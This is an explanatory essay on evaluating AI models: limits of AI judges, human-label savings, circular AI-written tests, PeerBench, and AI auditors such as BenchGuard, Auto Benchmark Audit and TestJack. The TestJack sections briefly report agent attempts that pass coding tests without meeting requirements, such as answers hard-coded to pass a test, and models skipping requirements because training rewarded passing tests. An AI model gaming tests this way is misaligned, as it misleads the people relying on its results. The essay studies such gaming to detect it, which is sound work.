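For all five models, the judges disagreed most on the hardest quarter of the problems. This is a concern because hard problems are also the ones that separate leading models. But the study doesn't show that a judge must be better at mathematics than the model it judges. Both judges had an answer key, and Ballon and colleagues didn't compare how well the judges and the models could solve the problems themselves. Omni-Judge lacked the skill to compare two answers. The review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that both judges made.

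A better judge can't fix a bad question either. Sixty-one of the problems that Ballon and colleagues set aside had originally come with a picture. GPT-5 correctly said that 28 of them couldn't be solved as given. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong. GPT-5 mini also rejected a correct and complete answer because the answer key listed only some of the solutions and it had been told to treat the key as correct.

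### How many human labels a judge can save

People can correct an AI judge's scores on a leaderboard by grading a sample of the answers themselves. Suppose the judge passes 90% of a model's 10,000 answers. People grade a random 200 of the 10,000 and pass 85%, while the judge passed 91% of the same 200. The judge was six points too lenient on the sample, so the corrected score is 84%.

Dorner and colleagues worked out how much human labour this can save. The saving depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones across a single model's answers. Even if the judge's verdicts are free and unlimited, the best possible method makes each human label worth no more than

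1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels. They then proved that if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are, ρ² is at most one half. Each human label is then worth at most two. A study that would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one.

An example shows why the saving is so small. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge grades 900 of the 1,000 answers correctly. The judge could make its 100 mistakes by accepting every answer, but then its verdicts would give no information about the model. The judge is most useful if it rejects all 100 wrong answers and, by mistake, 100 correct ones. Even then, a rejected answer is as likely to be right as wrong, so people still have to check. In this best case, the formula gives 1.8, which cuts 1,000 labels to about 560.

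The theorem rests on four assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each verdict. (A similar limit applies to the standard correction method when the judge gives probabilities.)
- People label a random sample of the answers.
- The corrected score has to be right on average, with no remaining bias.
- The judge is no more accurate than the model.

The last assumption is the easiest to avoid. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four, and if it makes a tenth as many, the limit is 20. A judge could be that much more accurate when the model is old or small, when checking is much easier than answering, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. In practice, the best possible gain on MMLU and MT-bench stayed below two except when the leading models of 2024 judged a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Dorner and colleagues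 also tried sampling separately from different groups of questions, but for leading models a judge still rarely more than doubled the value of a label.

The theorem is about estimating a model's score. It doesn't limit how much work AI could save in other tasks, such as finding faulty questions in a benchmark.

### Judges that only AI has checked

Researchers usually check an AI judge against human labels, but those are expensive, so AI sometimes supplies the labels instead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tested judges of code quality on 54 directories of code. Human experts had scored only 15 of them, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Most of the reported agreement is therefore agreement between AI systems, which the paper calls "a real weakness".

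The 15 human scores provide only a little outside evidence. Even if the labelling model had matched the experts on 15 new items, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. Matching them on the items used to calibrate it would be even weaker evidence.

The factuality labels in RewardBench 2 have a similar weakness, since they rest on agreement between two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude. Kohli avoided that benchmark because the panel included judges from both model families. The ground truth in the older RewardBench didn't depend on those models.

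### When AI writes the test

Using AI to write the questions can also make an evaluation circular. In *BenchBench*, the third project of that name, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write new tests of computer science, mathematics, medicine and reasoning about other people's thoughts. The models produced 16,669 questions, of which 14,893 passed automated checks. A panel of ten to twelve models then answered them.

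A model may write questions that suit its own family, but such effects were usually modest. On the English computer science test, which included the most families, six of the eight families did slightly better on their own questions than on the rest. GPT had the largest advantage, at 2.6 percentage points. Qwen did 3.1 points worse on its own questions, and Claude did 9.1 points worse.

These gaps partly reflect question difficulty, since Qwen and Claude wrote the two hardest sets. The whole panel averaged about 85% on Qwen's questions and 89% on everyone else's, which more than accounts for Qwen's apparent disadvantage. By the same rough comparison, difficulty explains only about a third of Claude's. There is no sign here that models consistently write tests in their own favour.

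Using AI to choose a test's questions can also bias the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* criticises Humanity's Last Exam for keeping only questions that five selected models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage against any newcomer, even one of equal ability. In the extreme case, models A and B can each solve half of all possible questions, but a test made only of questions that A solves and B fails will give A 100% and B zero.

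### An exam with outside examiners

*Benchmarking is Broken* says little about AI judges, despite its subtitle, "Don't Let AI be its Own Judge". It mainly objects that developers can train on public tests, choose which results to report and run their own evaluations. It argues that AI should instead take something like a university entrance exam, with secret questions, identical conditions and independent supervision.

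Its proposed system, PeerBench, has a working prototype. A contributor writes a private test along with a program that scores the answers. Before any model takes the test, the contributor submits a cryptographic fingerprint of both, which would expose any later change. The registered models then answer the questions. At least three reviewers see random portions of the test and rate its quality from −1 to 2. The test counts towards the models' scores according to the formula

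weight = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × contributor's reputation

where reputation is on a scale that stops at 2, and a negative weight becomes zero. A test with a quality of 1.5 from a contributor with a reputation of 1 would have a weight of 1.35. PeerBench eventually retires each test and publishes it with all the answers and reviews, so that anyone can look for faults.

Scoring answers with a program avoids AI judges, but it is much less suitable for essays or advice. PeerBench's review process is still partly circular, because a reviewer's reputation depends on how closely their ratings match the consensus, and reviewers can see one another's ratings. A reviewer who is the only one to notice a mistake in an answer key could therefore lose reputation despite being right. PeerBench also has no obvious way to stop reviewers from asking a chatbot for their ratings. Publishing retired tests is the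 better safeguard because it lets outsiders correct mistakes, although only after the scores have appeared.

A company may be able to train its next model on secret test questions once one of its models has answered them. Testing every model at the same time on new questions would prevent this, but developers would have to wait for the next session, and results from different sessions would be harder to compare. The prototype mostly scores models on request, despite some risk of contamination.

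*Benchmarking is Broken* answers several objections. It offers retired questions as practice material for researchers who need public tests for development. To address fears of hidden bias, it proposes using examiners from several institutions and publishing statistics on each test's topics and difficulty. It suggests that a neutral body such as NIST could run the exam, funded by modest fees and public money. These answers are reasonable, but they depend on enough experts continuing to write good questions that can be used only briefly.

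### Ways out of the circle

Judging is often easier than answering. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm in seconds that 83 × 97 is correct. A judge can therefore be useful even if it couldn't have produced the answer itself, which is one of the exceptions Dorner and colleagues allow.

How much easier judging an answer is than producing one depends on the task. In one case that Ballon and colleagues describe, the answer key gave a formula and the model gave a sum that looked nothing like it. Two mathematicians, with help from several AI models, had to prove the two were equal. Without an answer key, judging can be harder still. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o often failed to pick out the correct answer to questions it also struggled to answer. Confirming every claim in a long research report may take more work than writing the report.

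Another reply is that human judges have the same problems. The theorem on human labels applies equally to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model. People also disagree about faults. Two people reviewed 146 of the AI-written questions in *BenchBench* for fatal flaws and gave the same verdict on 97.3% of them. But nearly all the questions were sound, so most of that agreement could have arisen by chance, and the chance-corrected agreement was only 0.32.

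Still, people's errors seem to overlap less than AI judges' do. Kohli estimated that ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets, while nine AI judges were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The comparison somewhat overstates people's independence, because the majority's label counts as correct, so a mistake that most people make isn't counted as an error. But it still suggests that a human opinion may add more to an AI panel than another AI opinion. By the formula, at r = 0.39, a tenth AI judge adds only about 0.03 of an independent vote.

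The most convincing reply is that an AI judge can use evidence from outside itself. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes between judges that rely only on the text they receive and judges that carry out explicit checks before reaching a verdict. A judge that runs a program, looks up a source or repeats a calculation can discover that its initial judgment was wrong. The evidence may be faulty, as many of the tests in SWE-bench Verified were, but people can inspect a test or a source more easily than they can inspect a model's reasons for a verdict.

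Outside evidence can correct a ranking without catching every error. In the example where the judge scored model A at 92 and model B at 88, it had accepted 12 of A's wrong answers and 4 of B's. If running the answers as code exposed three-quarters of each model's wrongly accepted answers, A's score would fall to 83 and B's to 85, and B would rank first.

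## Can AI auditors find the faults in a benchmark?

An AI auditor reads a task's instructions, answer key and marking program, and reports any inconsistencies between them. This work has usually needed experts, as in OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified. If AI could do even part of the reading, people could audit far more benchmarks and repeat the audit whenever one changed.

How much to trust an auditor depends largely on what it produces. A mark out of five is hard to check without repeating the whole assessment. If the auditor points to a line in a file, a person can read that line in a minute or two. A few auditors also supply a test that anyone can run.

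### Marks out of five

In *MEQA*, Raldua Veuthey, Majid and colleagues (2025) scored nine cybersecurity benchmarks on 44 sub-criteria, each from 1 to 5. Three people scored them independently, giving identical marks on more than 80% of the sub-criteria and never differing by more than one point. GPT-4o then scored the benchmarks using the same definitions. Its marks tended to match people's, particularly when it gave a 1 or a 5. These are probably the easy cases, such as whether the evaluation code is public. GPT-4o was less dependable in the middle of the scale, where the answer is less obvious and an auditor is most useful.

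The totals don't separate the benchmarks well either. HarmBench-Cyber came first with a mean of 3.6, and WMDP-Cyber second with 3.5. Over 44 sub-criteria, a gap of 0.1 is about four points in total, so a handful of one-point changes could reverse the order. The standard deviations across sub-criteria were 1.3 and 1.6, which is high given that the maximum possible on this scale is 2. WMDP-Cyber must have done very well on some sub-criteria and very badly on others, which its mean doesn't show.

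Some of the sub-criteria are also debatable. One gives high marks to benchmarks that score answers from 1 to 10 and low marks to those that only mark them right or wrong. Even an AI that applied this rule perfectly would wrongly take points from a mathematics test with a sound answer key, which doesn't need such a scale.

*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used only AI ratings to check the quality of its questions. An automated system at Alibaba used research papers to generate the benchmark's 2,703 questions about microscope images. Four models rated a sample of 200 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows each model's own score on the benchmark, from 0 to 1.

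| Rater | Overall quality | Correctness of the answer key | Rater's own score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 4.74 | 4.81 | Not ranked |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.18 | 4.72 | 0.762 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.05 | 4.12 | 0.936 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.84 | 4.03 | 0.594 |

Xiao and colleagues treat these marks as strong evidence that the questions are of nearly expert quality. But no experts took part in this check, so it is unclear how reliably a 4 from any of these models indicates a good question. A lenient rater might give a poor question a 4.

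The raters also had connections to the benchmark. Qwen, which Alibaba makes, gave the highest marks. A Gemini model gave the second-highest, and another Gemini model had helped to write the questions. Four raters are too few to tell family preference from leniency. GPT-5.5 gave the lowest marks and also had the lowest score of any model on the benchmark. Its low marks could mean either that it noticed mistakes in the answer key or that it didn't understand the questions.

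Some disagreement between people and AI comes from badly worded criteria. In *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026) had five language models apply a checklist of 21 yes-or-no questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress that experts had already assessed. On one question, the models agreed with the experts only about 10% of the time. Random guessing would match about half the time, so the models had probably understood the question differently from the experts.

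The researchers then rewrote the checklist. They replaced vague terms with things a reader can observe, split double questions and removed questions that began with a condition. Agreement improved, even after correcting for chance. The improvement may partly reflect fitting the checklist to these studies, since disagreements on them had guided the rewriting, but the researchers also tried it on two other subjects.

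The checklist covers research papers rather than AI benchmarks, but the same approach could help with criteria such as "representative data". An AI could answer more consistently if asked whether a benchmark's makers say where their questions came from. But the answer wouldn't show whether the data is representative, because makers can describe a source fully and still have chosen a poor one.

### Findings that cite evidence

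Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard to find places where the parts of a task contradict each other. It is for benchmarks in which each task has an instruction, a reference solution, a script that marks answers, and a software environment to run them in. BenchGuard sends all four to a language model in a single request and asks it to work through six steps:

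1. Work out from the instruction what an answer should contain.
2. Check that the reference solution uses the right data and method.
3. Check that the marking script tests what the instruction asks for and accepts every valid form of answer.
4. Look for missing, contradictory or impossible requirements in the instruction.
5. Look for problems in the environment, such as missing software or wrong file paths.
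6. Remove duplicates and write a report. If one repair would fix two findings, they count as the same fault.

Each finding includes a reference to the relevant file, a suggested repair, and the model's estimate of how likely the fault is to be real. BenchGuard drops findings below 30%. Tu and colleagues warn that these estimates aren't calibrated, so an expert still has to check the findings.

The first test of BenchGuard used ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data analysis tasks that experts had already reviewed in several rounds. In one task, the agent had to use a file called ecg_1000hz.csv, but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the agent had to list drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the marking script looked for the name "Foscarnet". Each contradiction is obvious once someone compares the two lines. The benchmark's makers may have missed them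 because they already knew what they had intended.

The audit found 12 faults, and the benchmark's authors confirmed all of them. This is good evidence that AI can find real faults that experts have overlooked, but much weaker evidence about how many faults it misses. When Tu and colleagues tested five models against the list of 12, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, matched ten. But the list came from the audit, so it leaves out any fault the audit missed. Tu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't present the result as ordinary recall.

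### A list that the auditor didn't write

BIXBench Verified-50, a set of 50 bioinformatics tasks, allows a fairer test. Experts had revised 17 of the tasks without using BenchGuard. (Phylo, the company that published the set, employs several of the paper's authors.) Tu and colleagues divided the revisions into 24 issues.

| Auditor | Issues matched, out of 24 | Total findings | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
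| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 66 | $5.98 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 102 | $1.92 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 114 | $0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 43 | $2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 58 | $3.64 |
| Any of the five | 20 | 383 | $14.38 |

Combining the models helped a great deal, but only because the researchers kept every finding. Only 11 issues were found by three or more models, so a majority vote would have done worse than Opus alone. Voting makes sense for AI judges when nobody will check each verdict. An auditor's findings come with evidence, so a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm, but a real fault that the vote discarded would stay in the benchmark.

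Keeping every finding lets in many that are false or trivial. Tu and colleagues sorted through the 272 findings that didn't even partly match an expert issue. The largest group, 112, were objections to the marking that didn't show it would do any harm. Only 24 described a serious contradiction, and these covered only five tasks because several models had reported the same ones. In one task, the question was about a jackdaw but the expected answer seemed to be about a zebra finch. In another, the reference solution dropped two samples without any mention of it. All five models noticed this, though the experts had not marked it as a fault. Nobody has confirmed these five yet. The sorting took less than an hour, but that time may well have cost more than the audit itself, which cost $14.38.

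Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the five auditors, also decided which findings matched which issues. The total would have been 19 with GPT-5.4 doing the matching, or 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of 20. But the researchers checked every exact match behind the 20 by hand and found no errors, so generous matching is unlikely to explain the result.

A bigger limitation is that most of the faults on the list are of one kind. In 21 of the 24 issues, the instruction left something out, such as which statistical method to use. Only three involved a mistake in the reference solution, so the test gives little evidence of how well AI can find such mistakes.

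When the auditors also saw summaries of how an AI agent had attempted the tasks, Gemini 3.0 Flash's matches rose from 11 to 16, but Opus's fell from 13 to 8.

### An audit of 168 benchmarks

Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) worked on a much larger scale in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, starts from a benchmark's name and a link to its files. One agent downloads the files and records each task in a standard format, noting where to find the instruction, the answer and the marking code. A second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, looks through the files for faults. For each fault, it cites a file, explains the problem and suggests a repair.

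To judge how serious a fault is, the auditor imagines giving the instruction alone to five competent developers. There is no fault if most of them would produce something the tests accept, or if the task is clear but very difficult. A fault is minor if the developers could work out the missing information with some effort, and major if they would have no reasonable way to know what the tests require. A wrong answer key can also count as a major fault. For example, one question in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines images and text, shows a fresco of the Annunciation by Fra Angelico and asks what kind of building it was made for. The listed answer is a royal palace, but he painted it for a convent in Florence.

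Wang and colleagues used an AI auditor to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged 25.7% of them for at least one major issue and another 15.1% for minor issues only. The rate of major flags ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. The average cost was about 60 cents per task, which implies roughly $20,000 for the whole audit.

The auditor flagged 25.7% of tasks, and nobody has confirmed most of those flags. Human reviewers checked 56 of the major findings, fully agreeing with 73% and at least partly agreeing with 91%. One finding they rejected was that a task asking for links to official sources had an answer key that accepted only someone's personal copy of a program. The auditor will also have missed some faulty tasks, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 25.7%. Correcting the figure would require estimates of how often the auditor flags sound tasks and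 how often it passes faulty ones.

The reviewed findings also came from 12 prominent benchmarks, and the auditor may be less accurate on others. It flagged nearly every task in several of them, including BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks for the risk of misleading their users. Wang and colleagues intended to exclude systems for evaluating evaluations, but BenchRisk is on their list, with major issues flagged in 26 of its 27 "tasks". BenchRisk doesn't set tasks for models, so these flags probably come from applying the wrong standard. They are too few to affect the overall rate, but they show why people should check a very high flag rate before calling a benchmark broken.

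### How much did the auditor miss?

Wang and colleagues tested how many known faults Claude Opus 4.6 could find in three benchmarks. It found 14 of the 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, had independently repaired, 15 of the 24 known issues in BIXBench, and 10 of the 12 in ScienceAgentBench.

The last figure, 83%, is the highest but also the least informative, because the list came from BenchGuard's own audit, so one AI auditor was largely rediscovering what another had found. Recall was 67% and 62% on the other two lists, which came from people.

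Recall may be even lower on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in about 82 of its 500 tasks. Auto Benchmark Audit, reading only the task files, flagged 21 tasks as major and 36 as minor. Even if all 57 were among the tasks the engineers found faulty, the auditor would have missed about 25 others. The comparison is rough, since the engineers and the auditor may have had different standards for a serious fault. The auditor did flag both tasks that OpenAI used as examples when it retired the benchmark.

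The auditor finds more faults when it can also read records of agents attempting the tasks. Across eight benchmarks, adding the records raised the share of tasks with major flags by an average of 8.5 percentage points. People reviewed 25 such findings from SWE-bench Verified and fully agreed with 23. The auditor's findings depend heavily on the evidence it is given, though. On average, only 53% of the major issues it found with the records were also major when it worked without them.

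### Tests that anyone can run

BenchGuard and Auto Benchmark Audit examine tasks. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TESTJACK*, examine attempts that passed a coding benchmark's tests, to see whether the agent really did what the task asked. Their system, TestJack, rejects an attempt only if it can produce a new test that meets three conditions:

- The test checks something that the task's instructions require.
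- The reference solution passes it.
- The attempt fails it.

All three are necessary. Without the first, TestJack could reject a good attempt for a harmless difference from the reference solution, such as the wording of an error message. The second protects against an AI that misunderstands the task, because the reference solution will usually also fail a test based on that misunderstanding.

The auditor is an agent running on GPT-5.5. It sets up three copies of the software, one with the attempt, one with the reference solution and one with neither. It divides the instructions into separate requirements and notes which of them the official tests cover. Then it looks for weaknesses in the attempt, including code that the tests never run and answers hard-coded to pass a test. It writes new tests for anything suspicious and runs them. Finally, a second agent compares the new tests with the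 instructions and discards any that check for something the instructions don't require.

One task from SWE-bench Pro, for example, involved moving readers' notes between book records and reporting how many notes could not be moved because of a conflict. The official test contained exactly one conflict, so an attempt by GPT-5.6 passed even though it always reported one failure. TestJack exposed this by adding more conflicts. Yao and colleagues don't accuse the model of cheating, because the instructions mention "one failure" and a reader could misunderstand them.

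They audited 4,487 passing attempts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and rejected 1,545, or 34.4%.

| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Rejected | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
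| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |
| All | 4,487 | 34.4% | 50.6% | 33.2% |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for four-fifths of the rejected attempts. Its makers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of older benchmarks.

SWE-bench Verified has the lowest rate. The rate for SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as its replacement, is nearly four times as high, although the same model made all the attempts on both. The older benchmark may have more thorough tests, but contamination could also explain part of the difference. If a model reproduces the original repair from memory, its attempt will pass every test that the reference solution passes, so TestJack cannot reject it.

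### What a failed test proves

A failed test proves that the attempt and the reference solution behave differently in a particular situation, but an AI has to judge whether the instructions required the reference solution's behaviour. TestJack's verdicts therefore rest only partly on tests, although Yao and colleagues describe them as resting on tests instead of AI or human judgment. Their main results don't include a human review of a sample of rejections, which would show how often the AI misreads the instructions.

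Unclear instructions are common. One DeepSWE task required an indicator showing whether a text window was following new entries, but did not specify what the indicator should show when automatic scrolling was off. All 30 attempts that TestJack audited followed the same sensible reading, while the reference solution followed another.

If the instructions only imply a requirement, and more than half of the models usually ignore it, TestJack treats the instructions as at fault and doesn't reject attempts for missing that requirement. This prevents some unfair rejections, but it is partly circular, since the models' own behaviour helps to determine what the task requires. If most models overlook something that a careful programmer would include, TestJack doesn't count the omission against them. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that models may skip a clear requirement because their training rewarded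 them only for passing tests.

A cheaper version of TestJack shows how much the count depends on the method. It audits a few attempts at each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. On three benchmarks, it rejected 72.4% of the attempts that the full audit had rejected, for 15.4% of the cost. But it rejected 1,863 attempts in total, compared with the full audit's 1,265, and about half of the 1,863 were attempts the full audit had accepted. Yao and colleagues attribute these extra rejections mainly to unclear instructions, though some could also be real failures that the full audit missed.

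The cheaper version cost $4,037, which puts the full audit of those three benchmarks at about $26,000, or $9 per attempt. That is far more than the 60 cents per task for Auto Benchmark Audit, and the cost grows with every new model. Still, the attempts seem worth examining. When TestJack wrote new tests from the task files alone, it found only 13.4% of the failures that the full audit found. An auditor that reads only the benchmark will probably miss most of the ways an agent can pass without doing the work.

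### Why one audit raises scores and another lowers them

Auto Benchmark Audit raises models' scores. When Wang and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks with major flags, the leading entry's score rose from 79.2% to 84.1%. Removing the tasks with minor flags as well raised it to 90.8%. TestJack lowers scores, and it cut GPT-5.6's success rate on the same benchmark from 80.5% to 74.4%.

Both can be right, because they correct opposite errors. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Ten of the tasks it failed have faulty tests that reject correct work, and 12 of the attempts that passed don't meet the requirements.

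| Correction | Successes | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Remove the ten faulty tasks | 60 | 90 | 67% |
| Reject the 12 false successes | 48 | 100 | 48% |
| Both | 48 | 90 | 53% |

Neither correction is enough by itself. TestJack examines only attempts that passed, so it can never raise a score. It also assumes that the official tests require nothing beyond the instructions. If an unfair test rejected a good attempt, TestJack still counts it as a failure, so the 33.2% corrects for false successes but not for false failures.

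A rise in scores after an audit also doesn't prove that the auditor was right. Removing tasks that models tend to fail will raise their scores, even if those tasks are fair but difficult. Wang and colleagues partly address this by showing that their auditor also flagged many tasks that agents had passed.

Removing all flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified moved one entry up eight places and another down eight. But the two had originally been only ten tasks apart, which is probably too small a gap to show which was better. The top three stayed in the same order.

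Benchmark makers can repair a faulty task instead of keeping it as it is or dropping it. The ScienceAgentBench team repaired its faulty tasks after checking BenchGuard's findings. Tu and colleagues report that most scores then rose, by up to 2.0 points, while one fell by 1.9. The fall suggests that some of the credit given under the old version was undeserved.

### Auditors that are also contestants

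AI auditors often appear on the leaderboards they audit, or belong to the same family as models that do. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 audited SWE-bench Verified, where several entries use other Claude models. If Claude tends to call a task unclear when a Claude model would fail it, removing the flagged tasks will favour Claude models.

The published scores show no sign of a preference for Claude. Four of the top entries used the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, and started within 1.2 points of one another. After Wang and colleagues removed all the flagged tasks, the two Claude entries gained 11.0 and 11.9 points, Gemini 3 Flash 12.0 and MiniMax M2.5 12.2. Among three Terminal-Bench 2 entries that shared the ForgeCode scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 6.4 points, GPT-5.4 gained 5.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 7.5. These are only a few entries, but a strong preference would probably have been visible.

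In TestJack, GPT-5.5 audited attempts that included its own, so it could miss a mistake in its own work because it would make the same mistake again. A competitor whose work is wrongly rejected can run the test and dispute the result, but a missed mistake leaves no test to run. TestJack's rejections are therefore more trustworthy than its approvals, and a second auditor from another company would be most useful on the attempts that GPT-5.5 approved.

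Auditors from different companies notice different things. In BIXBench, an AI judge marks some of the answers. Of the five auditors, only GPT-5.4 reported cases where that judge might reject a valid method.

### Tasks without a right answer

All three systems need something definite to check against, such as an answer key, a reference solution or a marking script. BenchGuard isn't designed for open-ended conversation, and TestJack needs code that runs. Wang and colleagues left out tasks with subjective marking, such as creative writing, because these have no verifiable answer for their auditor to compare with the instruction.

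Their results therefore don't apply to arenas. Many known problems with arenas, such as private testing and unequal exposure, have nothing to do with individual questions, so an auditor couldn't find them even by reading every prompt.

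## How can an automated audit be checked with little human work?

Experts can check a small sample of tasks to estimate how often an AI auditor flags sound tasks and passes faulty ones. A short calculation then corrects the share of flagged tasks for these errors. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this calculation in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

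### From flags to faults

The calculation needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of faulty tasks that the auditor flags, which is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of sound tasks that it leaves unflagged. The auditor's flags are a mixture of faults it caught and false alarms:

flagged = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

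true rate = (flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a service wants to rank two benchmarks by their share of faulty tasks.

| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30% | 28% |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Calculation | 0.20 / 0.70 | 0.23 / 0.75 |
| Faulty | 28.6% | 30.7% |

A has more flags, but B has more faults. If each benchmark has 1,000 tasks, about 71 of A's 300 flags are false alarms, compared with 35 of B's 280. A service that measured the error rates only on A and applied them to both would estimate that 25.7% of B's tasks are faulty, and would still wrongly conclude that A has more faults. The service therefore has to measure the error rates separately for each benchmark.

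The same mistake can distort a comparison of models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, using Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models with one set of error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero.

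The correction made things worse because it divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Here it was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the error rates. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

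Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about reusing error rates. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, they show that the correction still works when the share of correct answers changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Fiedler's biology example shows that this condition can fail badly, and checking it requires new labels for each model or benchmark.

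### How precise is the corrected rate?

The corrected rate is uncertain because it relies on small samples of expert labels. Lee and colleagues give its approximate variance, which in the terms of an audit is

variance = [flagged × (1 − flagged) / n + (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / m₀ + true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / m₁] / J²

where n is the number of tasks the auditor has read, and experts have identified m₀ tasks as sound and m₁ as faulty. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of the variance on either side. (The published interval also includes small adjustments for small samples.) Having the auditor read more tasks shrinks only the first term.

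Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Intervals based on the judge's raw scores almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals also worked on real Chatbot Arena votes, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

Experts could instead label a random sample and ignore the AI. Lee and colleagues worked out how accurate the AI must be to improve on this. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% when half the tasks are faulty, which is the easiest case, and about 96% when 5% are faulty. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

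### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe another way to combine many AI verdicts with a few human ones, which often needs fewer labels. Experts label a random sample, and

estimate = average AI verdict on the other tasks + average of (expert verdict − AI verdict) on the sample

For example, an AI auditor flags 33% of the tasks in the sample and 30% of the rest, and experts find that 31% of the sample is faulty. The estimate is 30 + (31 − 33), or 28%. The experts' labels alone would give 31%, but the method corrects for the sample happening to contain a higher share of flagged tasks than the rest. The method makes no assumptions about how the AI works.

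With n tasks in the sample and N others,

variance = variance of (expert − AI) / n + variance of AI verdicts / N

When N is large, the first term matters most. Without the AI, the variance would be the variance of the experts' verdicts divided by n, so the method saves labels if the AI's errors vary less than the experts' verdicts do.

If the AI auditor and the experts disagree on 10% of tasks, the variance of the difference between their verdicts is roughly 0.10. When 30% of tasks are faulty, the variance of the experts' verdicts is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, and using the auditor cuts the number of labels needed by about half. When only 5% are faulty, the experts' variance is about 0.05, and using the auditor would double the number of labels needed. The auditor may therefore help least on the best benchmarks, which have the fewest faulty tasks.

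A refinement called PPI++ avoids most of this problem by giving the AI a weight, w:

estimate = expert average on the sample + w × (AI average elsewhere − AI average on the sample)

The method chooses w from the data, and w is close to zero if the AI adds nothing. With large samples, the result is at least as precise as a result from the experts alone.

The next table applies these formulas to benchmarks A and B, with 200 random expert labels for each. It assumes the benchmarks are large enough that only the expert labels limit precision.

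| Method | 95% margin for A | 95% margin for B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts alone | ±6.3 points | ±6.4 points |
| Flag-rate correction | ±6.6 | ±5.3 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.0 | ±4.3 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | ±4.5 | ±4.1 |

The estimated difference between A and B is only 2.1 points, and even with the best method its margin of error is about 6 points. Separating A from B would take about 1,700 labels for each benchmark. A service that can't collect that many should report a tie.

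### When the AI is worth using

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for how many labels the experts' sample is worth once the AI's verdicts are added:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n / total tasks))

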